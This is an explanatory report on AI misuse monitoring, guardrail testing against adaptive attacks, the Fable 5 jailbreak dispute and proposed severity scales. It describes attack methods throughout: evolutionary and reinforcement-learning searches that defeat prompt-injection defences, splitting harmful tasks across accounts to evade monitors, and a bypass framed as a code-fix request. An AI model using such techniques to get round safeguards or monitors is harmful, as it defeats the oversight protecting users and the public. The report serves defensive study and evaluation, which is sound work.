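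Grouping flags by customer helps further when a few customers account for much of the misuse. Phoenix reports that in one review Anthropic traced more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse to a single API customer. A reviewer can decide what to do about that account without reading all 100,000 conversations.

### From a flag to a ban

Anthropic's usage policy, which ConductAtlas quotes in *Safeguards Team Monitoring and Enforcement*, allows the company to slow, suspend or terminate a violator's access. Its staff rely on both automated flags and reports from users, according to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026).

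Banning accounts automatically would be a mistake at these error rates. In the example above, a company that banned every flagged user would act on about 128 harmless conversations for every harmful one. Human review prevents most of those errors, but it can be too slow for some attacks. The criminal who used one stolen token to take control of a victim's cloud systems needed about three hours, so a nightly review could easily have come too late. The attacker who collected login tokens for 34 hours would have been easier to stop partway through.

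A banned attacker can also open another account or switch to a competitor, as the Mali surveillance project did. Companies could make this harder by warning one another about stolen keys, payment details and methods of attack. They already share some of this in public threat reports, but slowly. Anthropic's September 2026 report covered cases from as far back as December 2025, and by the time it was published, an attacker could have changed everything that would identify them. Faster private warnings would be more useful, but one company's false accusation could lock an innocent customer out of several products.

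### Tasks split across sessions, accounts and models

Wybitul argues that access control would also stop attackers who split a harmful task into ordinary-looking questions, because unverified users couldn't get answers on a restricted subject, however innocent the question. This would work for questions that clearly belong to advanced virology, but much of a cyberattack consists of routine programming and network administration, and a developer can't require identification for all of that.

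The alternative is to examine the pieces together. A classifier or self-assessment can do this if they are all in one conversation, but if they are in separate sessions, the developer has to store and compare the sessions. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues describe one way to do this in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, which Anthropic has used for agents that operate a computer. A model summarises each interaction, then summarises the summaries, so that a reviewer can see a pattern without reading every record. For example, a summary of ten thousand clicks on an advertisement points to fraud that a reviewer couldn't detect from a single click. They call the method early research.

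Grouping conversations by account can make split attacks easier to detect. Suppose a monitor flags 10% of the pieces of a split attack and 1% of ordinary conversations, and each account has 50 conversations. A single flag is weak evidence, but if flags are independent, about 75% of attackers' accounts would have four or more, compared with 0.16% of ordinary accounts. The real gap would be smaller because flags aren't independent. For example, an honest penetration tester's work repeatedly triggers false alarms.

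If the attacker spreads the same 50 pieces over 50 accounts, no account has more than one flag and the rule isn't triggered. The developer then has to link the accounts another way, such as by a shared payment card or the same target. If the attacker uses several companies' models, or does part of the work with an open-weight model on their own hardware, no single developer has all the pieces.

There is little evidence on how well developers detect split tasks in practice. In its attempts against Fable 5.1, Trajectory Labs measured how much work the attacker saved by splitting tasks, but not whether anyone reviewing the records would have noticed. A better experiment would hide known split operations in a large sample of ordinary traffic and count how many the monitors found, at a stated false-positive rate. Until developers publish results like that, the misuse they report catching shows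 that detection sometimes works, but not how often it fails.

### Privacy and customers who keep their own records

A developer can compare sessions over time only if it stores them, but some businesses had contracts for zero data retention, under which the developer doesn't store their prompts and answers. According to *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, Anthropic required 30-day retention from 9 June 2026 for Fable, Mythos and future models of similar ability, even for these customers. Consumer plans didn't change, because Anthropic already kept those conversations for safety purposes. The company promised to log every time an employee looked at the business data, to delete the data after 30 days in almost all cases, and not to train models on it.

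Many customers still couldn't accept the data retention requirement. Banks, hospitals and law firms handle information that only certain people may see, and storing it with another company can require them to notify clients and rewrite contracts. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Anthropic dropped the requirement in September. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced Private Safety Processing, which monitors for misuse without retaining prompts and outputs.

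Anthropic's replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, lets customers keep the records in their own cloud storage, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberweapons or the use of stolen credentials. It sends any flags directly to the customer, whose staff investigate, so no Anthropic employee has to read the conversations. The system entered public beta in November, according to *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026).

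*Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026) confirms that customers investigate the alerts internally. This works well when a criminal has stolen a bank's key, because the bank is the victim and wants to know. It also works reasonably well against a dishonest employee, because large companies already monitor for insiders. It would work badly if the customer were the attacker, because the people receiving the alerts would be the ones causing them. Anthropic can limit this risk by choosing eligible customers carefully, but an operation spread over several customers could still go unnoticed if each one investigates only its own alerts.

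Until the new system was ready, Anthropic gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, so it couldn't look back through their conversations for the slow, scattered misuse that its 30-day rule was meant to catch.

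## Testing guardrails against attackers who adapt

Many of the low attack success rates that researchers report come from tests using attacks written before the guardrail existed, as did TS-Guard's good results on the AgentDojo benchmark. Real attackers who get a refusal change something and try again. An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defence and adjusted in response to what that defence does. Guardrails usually do much worse against these attacks.

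### Why a fixed list of attacks overstates safety

A fixed list contains attacks that worked on some earlier model. Developers of newer guardrails can read the same list, and many train on it, so a good score may show only that the guardrail recognises familiar examples. Meta SecAlign, a version of the Llama model retrained to resist prompt injection, let through 2% of AgentDojo's standard attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports a 96% success rate for new attacks developed against the same model.

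The same caution applies to counts of old jailbreaks. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 130 jailbreaks known to the bug bounty firm 0DIN worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The decline is good evidence that Anthropic fixed old vulnerabilities, but little evidence of how hard it is to find new ones.

Lists of attacks also transfer poorly between models. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) resent the messages from 62 successful attacks on three leading models. The messages worked 67% of the time on the model they had originally worked against, but only 12% of the time on the other two. A company that tests its agent with attacks collected from a competitor's model will therefore probably overestimate how well the agent resists attacks.

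The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks is still large for recent models. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested two Claude models with about 47,000 attempts each, using fixed disguises such as ciphers and role-play. These attempts succeeded 0.17% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. An automated search that rewrote its prompts after seeing the answers succeeded on 8.5% and 5.0% of harmful requests, respectively. The rates aren't strictly comparable because each search could include many prompts, but an attacker can do the same.

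### The conditions of a sound test

In a sound test, the attacker knows how the defence works. Security practice has assumed this since the nineteenth century, because attackers can read published papers, question former employees or work out the design by probing the system. Secrecy may add less protection than designers hope. MELON, a defence against prompt injection, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral one. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, MELON treats them as caused by planted text. Nasr and colleagues' automated search beat MELON 76% of the time without information about this method, and 95% of the time with full information.

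The attacker should also see how the defence responds. Anthropic let British and American government testers see its classifiers' scores directly, which is more access than most real attackers could get. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* explains that the scores helped the testers refine their attacks. Unlike a plain refusal, a score shows an attacker that one failed attempt came closer than another.

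Finally, the attacker should have many tries and a stated budget of time, money or queries. The right budget depends on the threat. Nasr and colleagues assume ample computing power and argue that a defence isn't secure if a cluster of ordinary hardware can beat it in a day. That standard comes from cryptography. It suits a guardrail that has to stop a state team but is stricter than necessary for one meant to discourage petty criminals, most of whom won't rent a cluster. A useful test reports how often attacks succeed at several budgets, so readers can pick the one that matches their threat model.

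### Twelve published defences

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve defences this way. The originally published attack success rates were near zero for most of them. The paper appeared in October 2025 and at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

| Type | Defences | How they work | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
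| Prompting | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Mark the trusted text, repeat the user's request after outside text, or add a specially optimised instruction | 95% or more against all three |
| Training | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, Meta SecAlign | Retrain the model on examples of attacks | 96% to 100% |
| Filtering | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | Put a separate classifier in front of the model | 71% against PIGuard, about 90% or more against the others |
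| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel, MELON | Run a hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | Every case tested against Data Sentinel, 95% against MELON |

These rates come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences. The attacker in the StruQ test, for instance, only had to make the model print a chosen phrase, which is much easier than getting an agent to send someone's files away.

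The researchers used four ways of searching for attacks. Each repeats a loop of proposing candidates, scoring them, keeping the best and revising them.

- Gradient methods use the model's internal calculations to estimate which changes to the text would help. The researchers found these unreliable.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it when its attempts get closer to success.
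- Evolutionary search keeps a pool of promising attempts and has a language model produce variations on them.
- Human testers use their own judgement and creativity.

The evolutionary search had up to 800 queries per scenario, but the median successful search took only 13 against an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro with no added defence. Spotlighting raised the median to 14 and PIGuard raised it to 46, but 46 automated queries still cost very little. PIGuard also cut the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%, which would make most products unusable.

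The success rates above 90% depend partly on which model the defence was protecting. With GPT-5 Mini, the same search succeeded in 75% of scenarios without an added defence and in 47% to 81% with one. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would have broken GPT-5 Mini in most scenarios as well, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

The human contest offered $20,000 in prizes and drew more than 500 people, who tried to hijack agents in 40 challenges and together beat all 40. On 29 scenarios that both people and the evolutionary search attacked, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. The best individual who tried all 29 managed 75%. Counting a success when any one of hundreds of people gets through is the right measure if that person can share the method.

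The contest also shows why success rates per submission can mislead. People hijacked an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.3% of submissions without the PromptGuard filter and 23.8% with it. The filter is unlikely to have made the agent easier to hijack. More likely, different people attacked the two versions, or people got better with practice.

Nasr and colleagues left out designs such as CaMeL, which fix the agent's plan before it reads any hostile text, because they reasoned that their attacks would be bound to fail in most of the scenarios. Their results are therefore evidence against relying on a model to recognise or resist an attack, but not against limiting what the agent can do.

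### Eight defences with the attacker inside

An earlier experiment gave attackers even more information. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, tested eight defences against prompt injection: three detectors, four changes to the agent's input and one form of retraining. The attacker could see all the parameters of both the agent and the defence, and used them to optimise the planted text. Across 100 test cases, the attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against every defence.

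One of the detectors, a small model trained to spot prompt injection, flagged 61% of the original attacks. After the attacker optimised the text, it flagged 1% of attacks on one agent and 10% on the other. Retraining cut the success rate of ordinary attacks on one agent from 56% to 12%, but it also failed once the attacker adapted.

The agents ran on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, which were small even then. Nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI has this kind of access to their leading models. The results matter more for a company that protects its agent with a downloadable screening model, because an attacker can download the model too and get the same access to it.

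### From the first try to the fifteenth

Jain and colleagues' benchmark, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, used newer models and showed the attacker only the defender's replies and the scores. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attacked itself and the other two in 21 scenarios, such as getting the defender to reveal a password or to approve a paper based on a forged review score. Each attacker faced each defender five times per scenario, for a total of 945 contests. The attacker had up to 15 rounds per contest and could learn from earlier rounds, while the defender started afresh each round.

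| Defender | Attack success within 1 round | Within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

A test that stopped after one round would have revealed almost no problems in any of these models. The curves were still rising at round 15, so the second column doesn't show the maximum.

The table alone doesn't show that the attackers learned anything. Each defender faced 315 first rounds, and a true success rate of 0.5% could easily produce no successes in 315 tries. Over 15 independent tries, the same rate would give

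1 − 0.995¹⁵ ≈ 7.2%,

which is close to the result for Opus. Jain and colleagues therefore ran a control on three scenarios. Attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the defender's responses succeeded in 13 of 36 contests. Attackers who had the same 15 tries but no record of the earlier ones succeeded in none. This is strong evidence that the feedback mattered, at least in those scenarios.

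It also suggests that memory helps the defender. Attacks succeeded in 31.5% of contests when the defender could remember earlier rounds, compared with 57.4% when it couldn't. If a product treats each conversation as unrelated to the last, an attacker can keep trying without penalty, which is one more reason to compare sessions from the same account.

The averages hide large differences between defenders, so a developer who looked only at the overall rate could easily fix the wrong weakness. In a follow-up with 60 contests per defender, Opus gave away the password in 30 and Gemini in 3, while Gemini accepted the forged review score in 26 and Opus never did. Adding one paragraph that told the defenders to trust the main task over later contradictions eliminated successful attacks in the forged-score scenario and one similar scenario, but did not help protect the password.

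The agents in this benchmark had no real tools, so a successful attack produced a wrong answer, not a harmful action. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence about harmful actions. It describes a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. The agents used ordinary tools, wrote code or operated a computer. In most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and hide this from the user by keeping any sign of it out of the agent's final answer.

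People succeeded 8,648 times, at least once against every model. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If attempts were independent, an attacker facing the 0.5% rate would need about 140 tries for an even chance of success. Successes grew roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that people were running out of ideas. Some attack templates also worked across 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several companies' models.

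Participants had advantages over real attackers because they could read the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. But the agent responded only once to each planted text, so they could not manipulate it gradually over a long conversation. Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within one turn, which seems reasonable for an average attacker but not for a determined one.

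### Evidence that jailbreaks now take longer

The best evidence of improvement comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, often with their developers' cooperation. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. AISI's experts took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the earlier model, using a publicly known weakness. On the later one, they had to invent a new method and took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. AISI expects a novice would take far longer.

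AISI had still found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The improvement was also very uneven. In a talk that month, *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) said that AISI took about five hours to get help with biological misuse and 10 minutes to get other harmful content. Among the latest models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours. A developer can therefore publish excellent results for one kind of harm while its model remains easy to jailbreak for another.

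More capable models don't automatically have this protection. In data from an earlier public contest, general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much effort each company puts into its defences. That is fairly encouraging, because a company can decide to put in more effort.

However, hours of expert time may become a less useful measure. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attacker who obtains such a technique needs computing power and queries more than expertise.

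### The tests before Fable 5's launch

Fable 5 went through much longer testing. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, AISI, several private firms and the company's own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking its guardrails before launch. None found a universal jailbreak, here meaning a method that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic published the statement in June 2026 while contesting an order over a reported bypass, so it had a strong incentive to present the testing favourably. It also said perfect resistance to jailbreaks probably isn't possible for any company today.

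Anthropic gave testers realistic jobs, such as exploiting flaws, writing ransomware and taking over a target system. It sensibly chose jobs that its older models could usually complete, so if Fable 5 failed, the likely reason was the guardrails rather than a lack of ability. Anthropic also ran a public contest with Gray Swan, in which people attacked Opus 4.8 while it was protected by very similar guardrails. The contest had received about 100,000 attempts by 5 June.

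AISI's testing is the most informative. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the agent to carry out several malicious steps in a row. They couldn't yet get it to complete long attacks reliably, but they were still improving the method when Fable 5 launched.

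Anthropic had said it expected the guardrails to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. AISI's results are roughly consistent with that, but they leave little margin. They also can't be used to extend the trend from 10 minutes to seven hours. AISI warned that it had to adapt its methods to long agent tasks in a short testing period, so the time it took doesn't measure how Fable 5 compares with other models.

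There is less independent evidence about the later models. Trajectory Labs found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5.1 either, but Anthropic had hired the firm. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release.

Franco's results suggest that newer models don't always resist attacks better. The two kinds of attack that he ran against all three models succeeded 5.8% of the time against Opus 4.8, 2.7% against Fable 5 and 8.2% against Fable 5.1. He used a newer attacking model for Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the increase, but probably not all of it. The success rate of simple persuasion rose from 0.4% to 7.6%, while that of the more elaborate search rose only from 5.0% to 8.8%.

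### Why the two bodies of evidence differ

Researchers break nearly every published defence, yet Anthropic says thousands of hours of attacks on Fable 5 had produced no universal jailbreak by launch. Much of this difference comes from what each group counts as success. In most of Nasr and colleagues' tests of prompt injection, an attack succeeded if it made the agent do one forbidden thing. Anthropic's claim is about a method that unlocks most or all hacking tasks. AISI's testing of Fable 5 gave different results by these two standards. Its experts got forbidden answers within hours, but days later they still had no reliable way to complete a long attack.

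Even a single answer can be hard to classify. Franco had five AI models judge 6,840 apparent successes, and the share rated harmful ranged from 20% to 66.5% depending on the model. The choice of judge could therefore more than triple the measured attack success rate. People disagree too. Soon after Fable 5's launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, but Anthropic denied that the result was a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

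How well a guardrail works also depends on the subject it covers. Few people have an innocent reason to ask for a step-by-step guide to making a pathogen, so a classifier can block that text without upsetting many users. Misuse of a hijacked email agent is harder to block because the agent may only forward a message, which honest users do every day. Nasr and colleagues tested eight of their twelve defences on agents facing this harder problem. Franco found a similar difference between subjects in Anthropic's models. Attacks on both Fable models almost never produced exploits or ransomware, which the extra screens cover, but persuasion got Fable 5.1 to help with psychological manipulation 45.6% of the time.

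A company can also repair its product after each attack, while a prototype stays as its authors published it. AISI's *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* lists other measures available to a company that runs the model on its own servers, including real-time monitors and restricted access. An attacker who needs 800 tries against such a product may lose their account long before the last try. But a commercial product isn't necessarily more secure. Google's Model Armor did about as badly as the free filters.

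Products also usually have several layers of guardrails, and AISI links the improvement it measured to companies layering monitors and better training. But Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still got past several filters combined, probably because similar filters miss the same attacks. Combining a classifier with account bans and limits on tool calls should work better, because text that gets past the classifier doesn't give the agent new permissions.

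The evidence supports treating guardrails as a way to make attacks harder. A few companies have made a few kinds of misuse much harder. No test has shown that a guardrail based on recognising attacks can keep out an attacker who has enough time.

### Reading a claimed block rate

In one of Anthropic's tests, Fable 5's cyber guardrails flagged 407 of 410 attempts to build attacks on V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, a block rate of 99.3%. Anthropic didn't present this as a measure of resistance to jailbreaks, and the checklist below shows why it shouldn't be used as one.

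| Question to ask | Why it matters | Answer for the V8 test |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone try to get past the guardrail? | Old or undisguised attacks are the easiest to catch | No. The model simply received the tasks |
| What did the attacker know and see? | Knowledge and feedback make attacks much more effective | Nothing, since there was no attacker |
| How many tries, and how much time? | A rate for one try says little about the hundredth | Several runs per flaw, with no changes to evade a block |
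| What counted as a block? | A late block may leave the attacker with useful work | A flag at any point. On average it came after 27 turns |
| Which harms did the test cover? | Protection against one harm may not extend to another | Exploits for one piece of software |
| Was it the whole product or one layer? | Other layers may catch what this one misses, or fail with it | The cyber guardrails only, without account bans or later review |
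| How many harmless requests did the same setting block? | A guardrail that blocks everything would score 100% | The test had no harmless requests |
| Who ran the test, and can others repeat it? | Developers choose which results to publish | Anthropic. The benchmark is public, but the classifiers are not |

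## Responding when a guardrail is bypassed

Testers with enough time usually find a way past a guardrail, so a developer needs a plan for when someone does. The steps are much the same as for an ordinary software flaw:

1. Receive the report. Outsiders need a channel they can find, and staff need to monitor it at all hours.
2. Reproduce the bypass. Staff repeat the attack, try variations and give other models the same task, to find out whether attackers gain anything new.
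3. Rate its severity, so that staff deal with the worst cases first.
4. Contain it. The developer can ban accounts, limit a feature to verified customers or, in the worst case, take the model offline.
5. Repair the guardrail, usually by retraining a classifier or adding one.
6. Retest with the original attack, new variations and harmless requests, because a repair can block honest users.
7. Tell the people affected. Customers need to know what has changed, other developers may have the same weakness, and authorities may need to warn likely victims.

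A developer may have to contain a dangerous bypass before it finishes rating its severity. In June 2026, Anthropic's customers lost access to its best public model for nearly three weeks because of a dispute over how serious one bypass was.

### From launch to suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Within 48 hours, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed its restrictions and posted screenshots of answers on hacking, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only public information. It added that persuading a model to answer requests it would normally refuse doesn't switch off the separate classifiers. This defence is plausible but relies on Anthropic's own review.

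The report that led to the suspension came from Amazon, which has invested billions in Anthropic. Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify software flaws, and in one case to write code demonstrating an attack, by asking it to fix a program rather than review its security.

Amazon called administration officials on Thursday evening, and at least five other companies had called by Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The White House asked the National Security Agency for help. The agency replied that it believed someone could remove Fable 5's guardrails, as Wired reported in *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable* (2026).

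Talks between officials and Anthropic failed on Friday. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without explaining the threat. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone that night.

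David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). Anthropic said that day that it had received only verbal evidence of a possible narrow bypass.

The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic responded promptly. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an official claims that the company said Amodei was at a wellness retreat and out of reach. A source close to Anthropic denies this and says executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

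### The dispute over severity

The government's concern was reasonable in principle, because only guardrails keep Fable 5's users from Mythos 5's hacking abilities. Sacks argued that a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor. Tom's Hardware cites a report that the White House suspected a China-linked group of accessing Mythos. Anthropic says officials never raised this when they discussed the bypass.

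Anthropic replied that the bypass hadn't unlocked those abilities. It tested other models and found that many less capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one attack demonstration.

Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, to review Amazon's report. She concluded that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse for defenders, who need to ask for repairs and for tests that confirm the repairs work (Kahn, *'Fix this code'*, 2026). Anthropic chose the reviewer, but many other security experts reached similar conclusions. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told Axios that only the Mythos models could turn such demonstrations into fully autonomous attacks (*Cyber leaders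 defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026).

Stamos organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. It had 126 signatures when SC Media published *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. The signatories argued that the suspension hurt defenders while attackers could still use other models. Defense One (2026) reported that they also wanted transparent rules that give companies "appropriate time" to fix a problem. Zack Korman, co-founder of an AI security startup, said that the letter contradicted itself and that most defenders couldn't use Mythos anyway.

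Anthropic's tests are good evidence that the flaws in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new. They are weaker evidence about the bypass technique itself, which might also have worked on flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. The blogger thezvi proposed a way to settle this in *The Once And Future Fable #3*. Testers would attack unpatched code that Mythos could exploit but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. They would use Fable 5 and the bypass, without being told where the flaw is, and their results would be compared with those of people using the two weaker models.

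On the published evidence, the bypass looks minor and the suspension disproportionate. The suspension also interrupted outside testing of the model. Hall reports that the bug bounty firm 0DIN had to stop partway through its tests, and thezvi notes that the controls also shut out the UK's AISI.

### The repair and what it cost

The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 came back the next day with a new classifier, which Anthropic had trained to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

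The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre, examined the guardrails before and after the repair. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic doesn't claim that CAISI verified the 99% figure, although some commentators have since written that CAISI did.

The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, much as Moussouris had warned. Anthropic didn't publish the size of the increase. It probably accepted the increase to satisfy the government, since it had already described the behaviour as routine defensive work.

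The repair shows that a developer can close a known gap in under three weeks without retraining the main model. That is an advantage over open-weight models, where people can keep using the old copy. But the 99% block rate covers only one technique, which Anthropic had already studied. A more demanding retest would give the people who found the bypass time to look for another in the repaired model.

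Other ways to bypass the guardrail almost certainly remained, since the repair targeted one technique and 0DIN had already found 11 older jailbreaks that worked at launch. In August, the research non-profit FAR.AI published *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which tests leading models against a sample of common jailbreaks. Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed, but finding a universal jailbreak for other models cost only about $58 in one case and $278 in another. Passing did not make a model safe, however. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

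Theory also gives a reason to expect more bypasses. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. The important practical questions are how long the next bypass takes to find and how much harm it allows.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

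The June dispute was hard to settle partly because the industry had no agreed way to rate how serious a bypass is. In July, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The levels are 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) and 4 (critical). Each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

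The rating depends on four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the bypass takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score is for output that matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts.
- Breadth is how many different targets and kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with AI models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
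- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. One that is already public gets the full score.

Staff add up the four scores to get a provisional level, which they can raise but not lower. They might raise it, for example, if no quick repair is possible or if the bypass is more dangerous when combined with another. If the capability gain is zero, the rating stays at level 0 regardless of the other scores.

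Two invented bypasses show how this works. The levels are rough judgements.

| Criterion | A phrase on social media gets an agent to find common website flaws | A method that experts reported privately gets an agent to attack unknown flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | None, since free scanners find the same flaws | Very high, since it speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | High: it works on most websites | High: it works on many kinds of software |
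| Ease of weaponisation | High: it works on the first try | Moderate: each attack takes hours of skilled prompting |
| Discoverability | Highest, because it is public | Lowest, because it took months and is still secret |
| Likely level | 0 | 3 |

The private method deserves the urgent response, even though the public phrase would probably get more press coverage. If someone leaked the method, its discoverability score would rise sharply and the rating could well increase to 4.

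The baseline for capability gain changes over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell before any other tool did would have been serious, but it would rate 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

A moving baseline makes sense for measuring what one bypass adds. But if one company releases a powerful model with weak guardrails, bypasses of everyone else's models get lower ratings, even though the public is in more danger.

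### Criticism of the draft

Amazon's bypass would probably rate 0 on the draft scale, judging by Anthropic's own test results. The draft therefore gives decisive weight to the argument Anthropic was making in June. That argument is good, but outsiders have reason to want a say in the scale. The newsletter Resilient Cyber objects that a scale owned by the companies it rates will lack credibility, and would prefer that an independent body own it, such as OWASP, a non-profit that sets software security standards. The newsletter's author helped found OWASP's own scoring project for AI flaws, so isn't neutral either.

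Resilient Cyber also objects that the draft ignores where the model is running. The same jailbreak matters far more in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot. Security teams have had the same problem with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates software flaws from 0 to 10 without considering whether anyone is exploiting them. Resilient Cyber cites research that found that choosing which flaws to fix by that score alone was no better than choosing at random.

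The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, proposed a different scale in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), four days before Anthropic described its criteria. The CNAS scale also has four criteria, three of which roughly match Anthropic's. The fourth, depth, is whether a bypass works for one answer, a longer conversation or a long agent task. Depth would be a useful addition for agents. CNAS notes that AISI jailbroke Fable 5 for single answers within hours but took days to extend the jailbreak to multi-step agent tasks.

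CNAS proposes that CAISI and the NSA receive reports of bypasses, reproduce each one, test it on models across the industry and rate it. The government's response would depend on the rating and could range from asking for a repair to cutting off public access. Such a process could have checked Anthropic's claim about weaker models before anyone imposed export controls.

Adoption of the CJS scale seems to have been slow. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave supported the scale and urged other developers to work on it too. Since then, no developer outside the original group appears to have announced that it uses the scale.

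### Bug bounties and other reporting channels

A developer can repair only the bypasses it knows about, so it needs outsiders to report what they find. Some companies pay for these reports through bug bounties. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of questions about biological threats. Participants have to apply, and those accepted get free access to a model with Anthropic's latest classifiers.

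They must also sign a non-disclosure agreement that bars them from discussing any jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has fixed it. Some secrecy is sensible, because attackers could use a working jailbreak before it is fixed. Secrecy after the fix is harder to justify, because it keeps the public from learning how often guardrails fail and may stop a researcher from warning another company whose model has the same weakness.

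After the suspension, Anthropic opened a separate programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an agreement, report it to other affected companies and publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. This programme pays nothing, though Anthropic has warned that without well-paid legitimate channels, a malicious researcher may prefer to sell a jailbreak on the black market.

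Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a specific route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google points people to the feedback buttons in its products, which have no place to describe the jailbreak method. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on making a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

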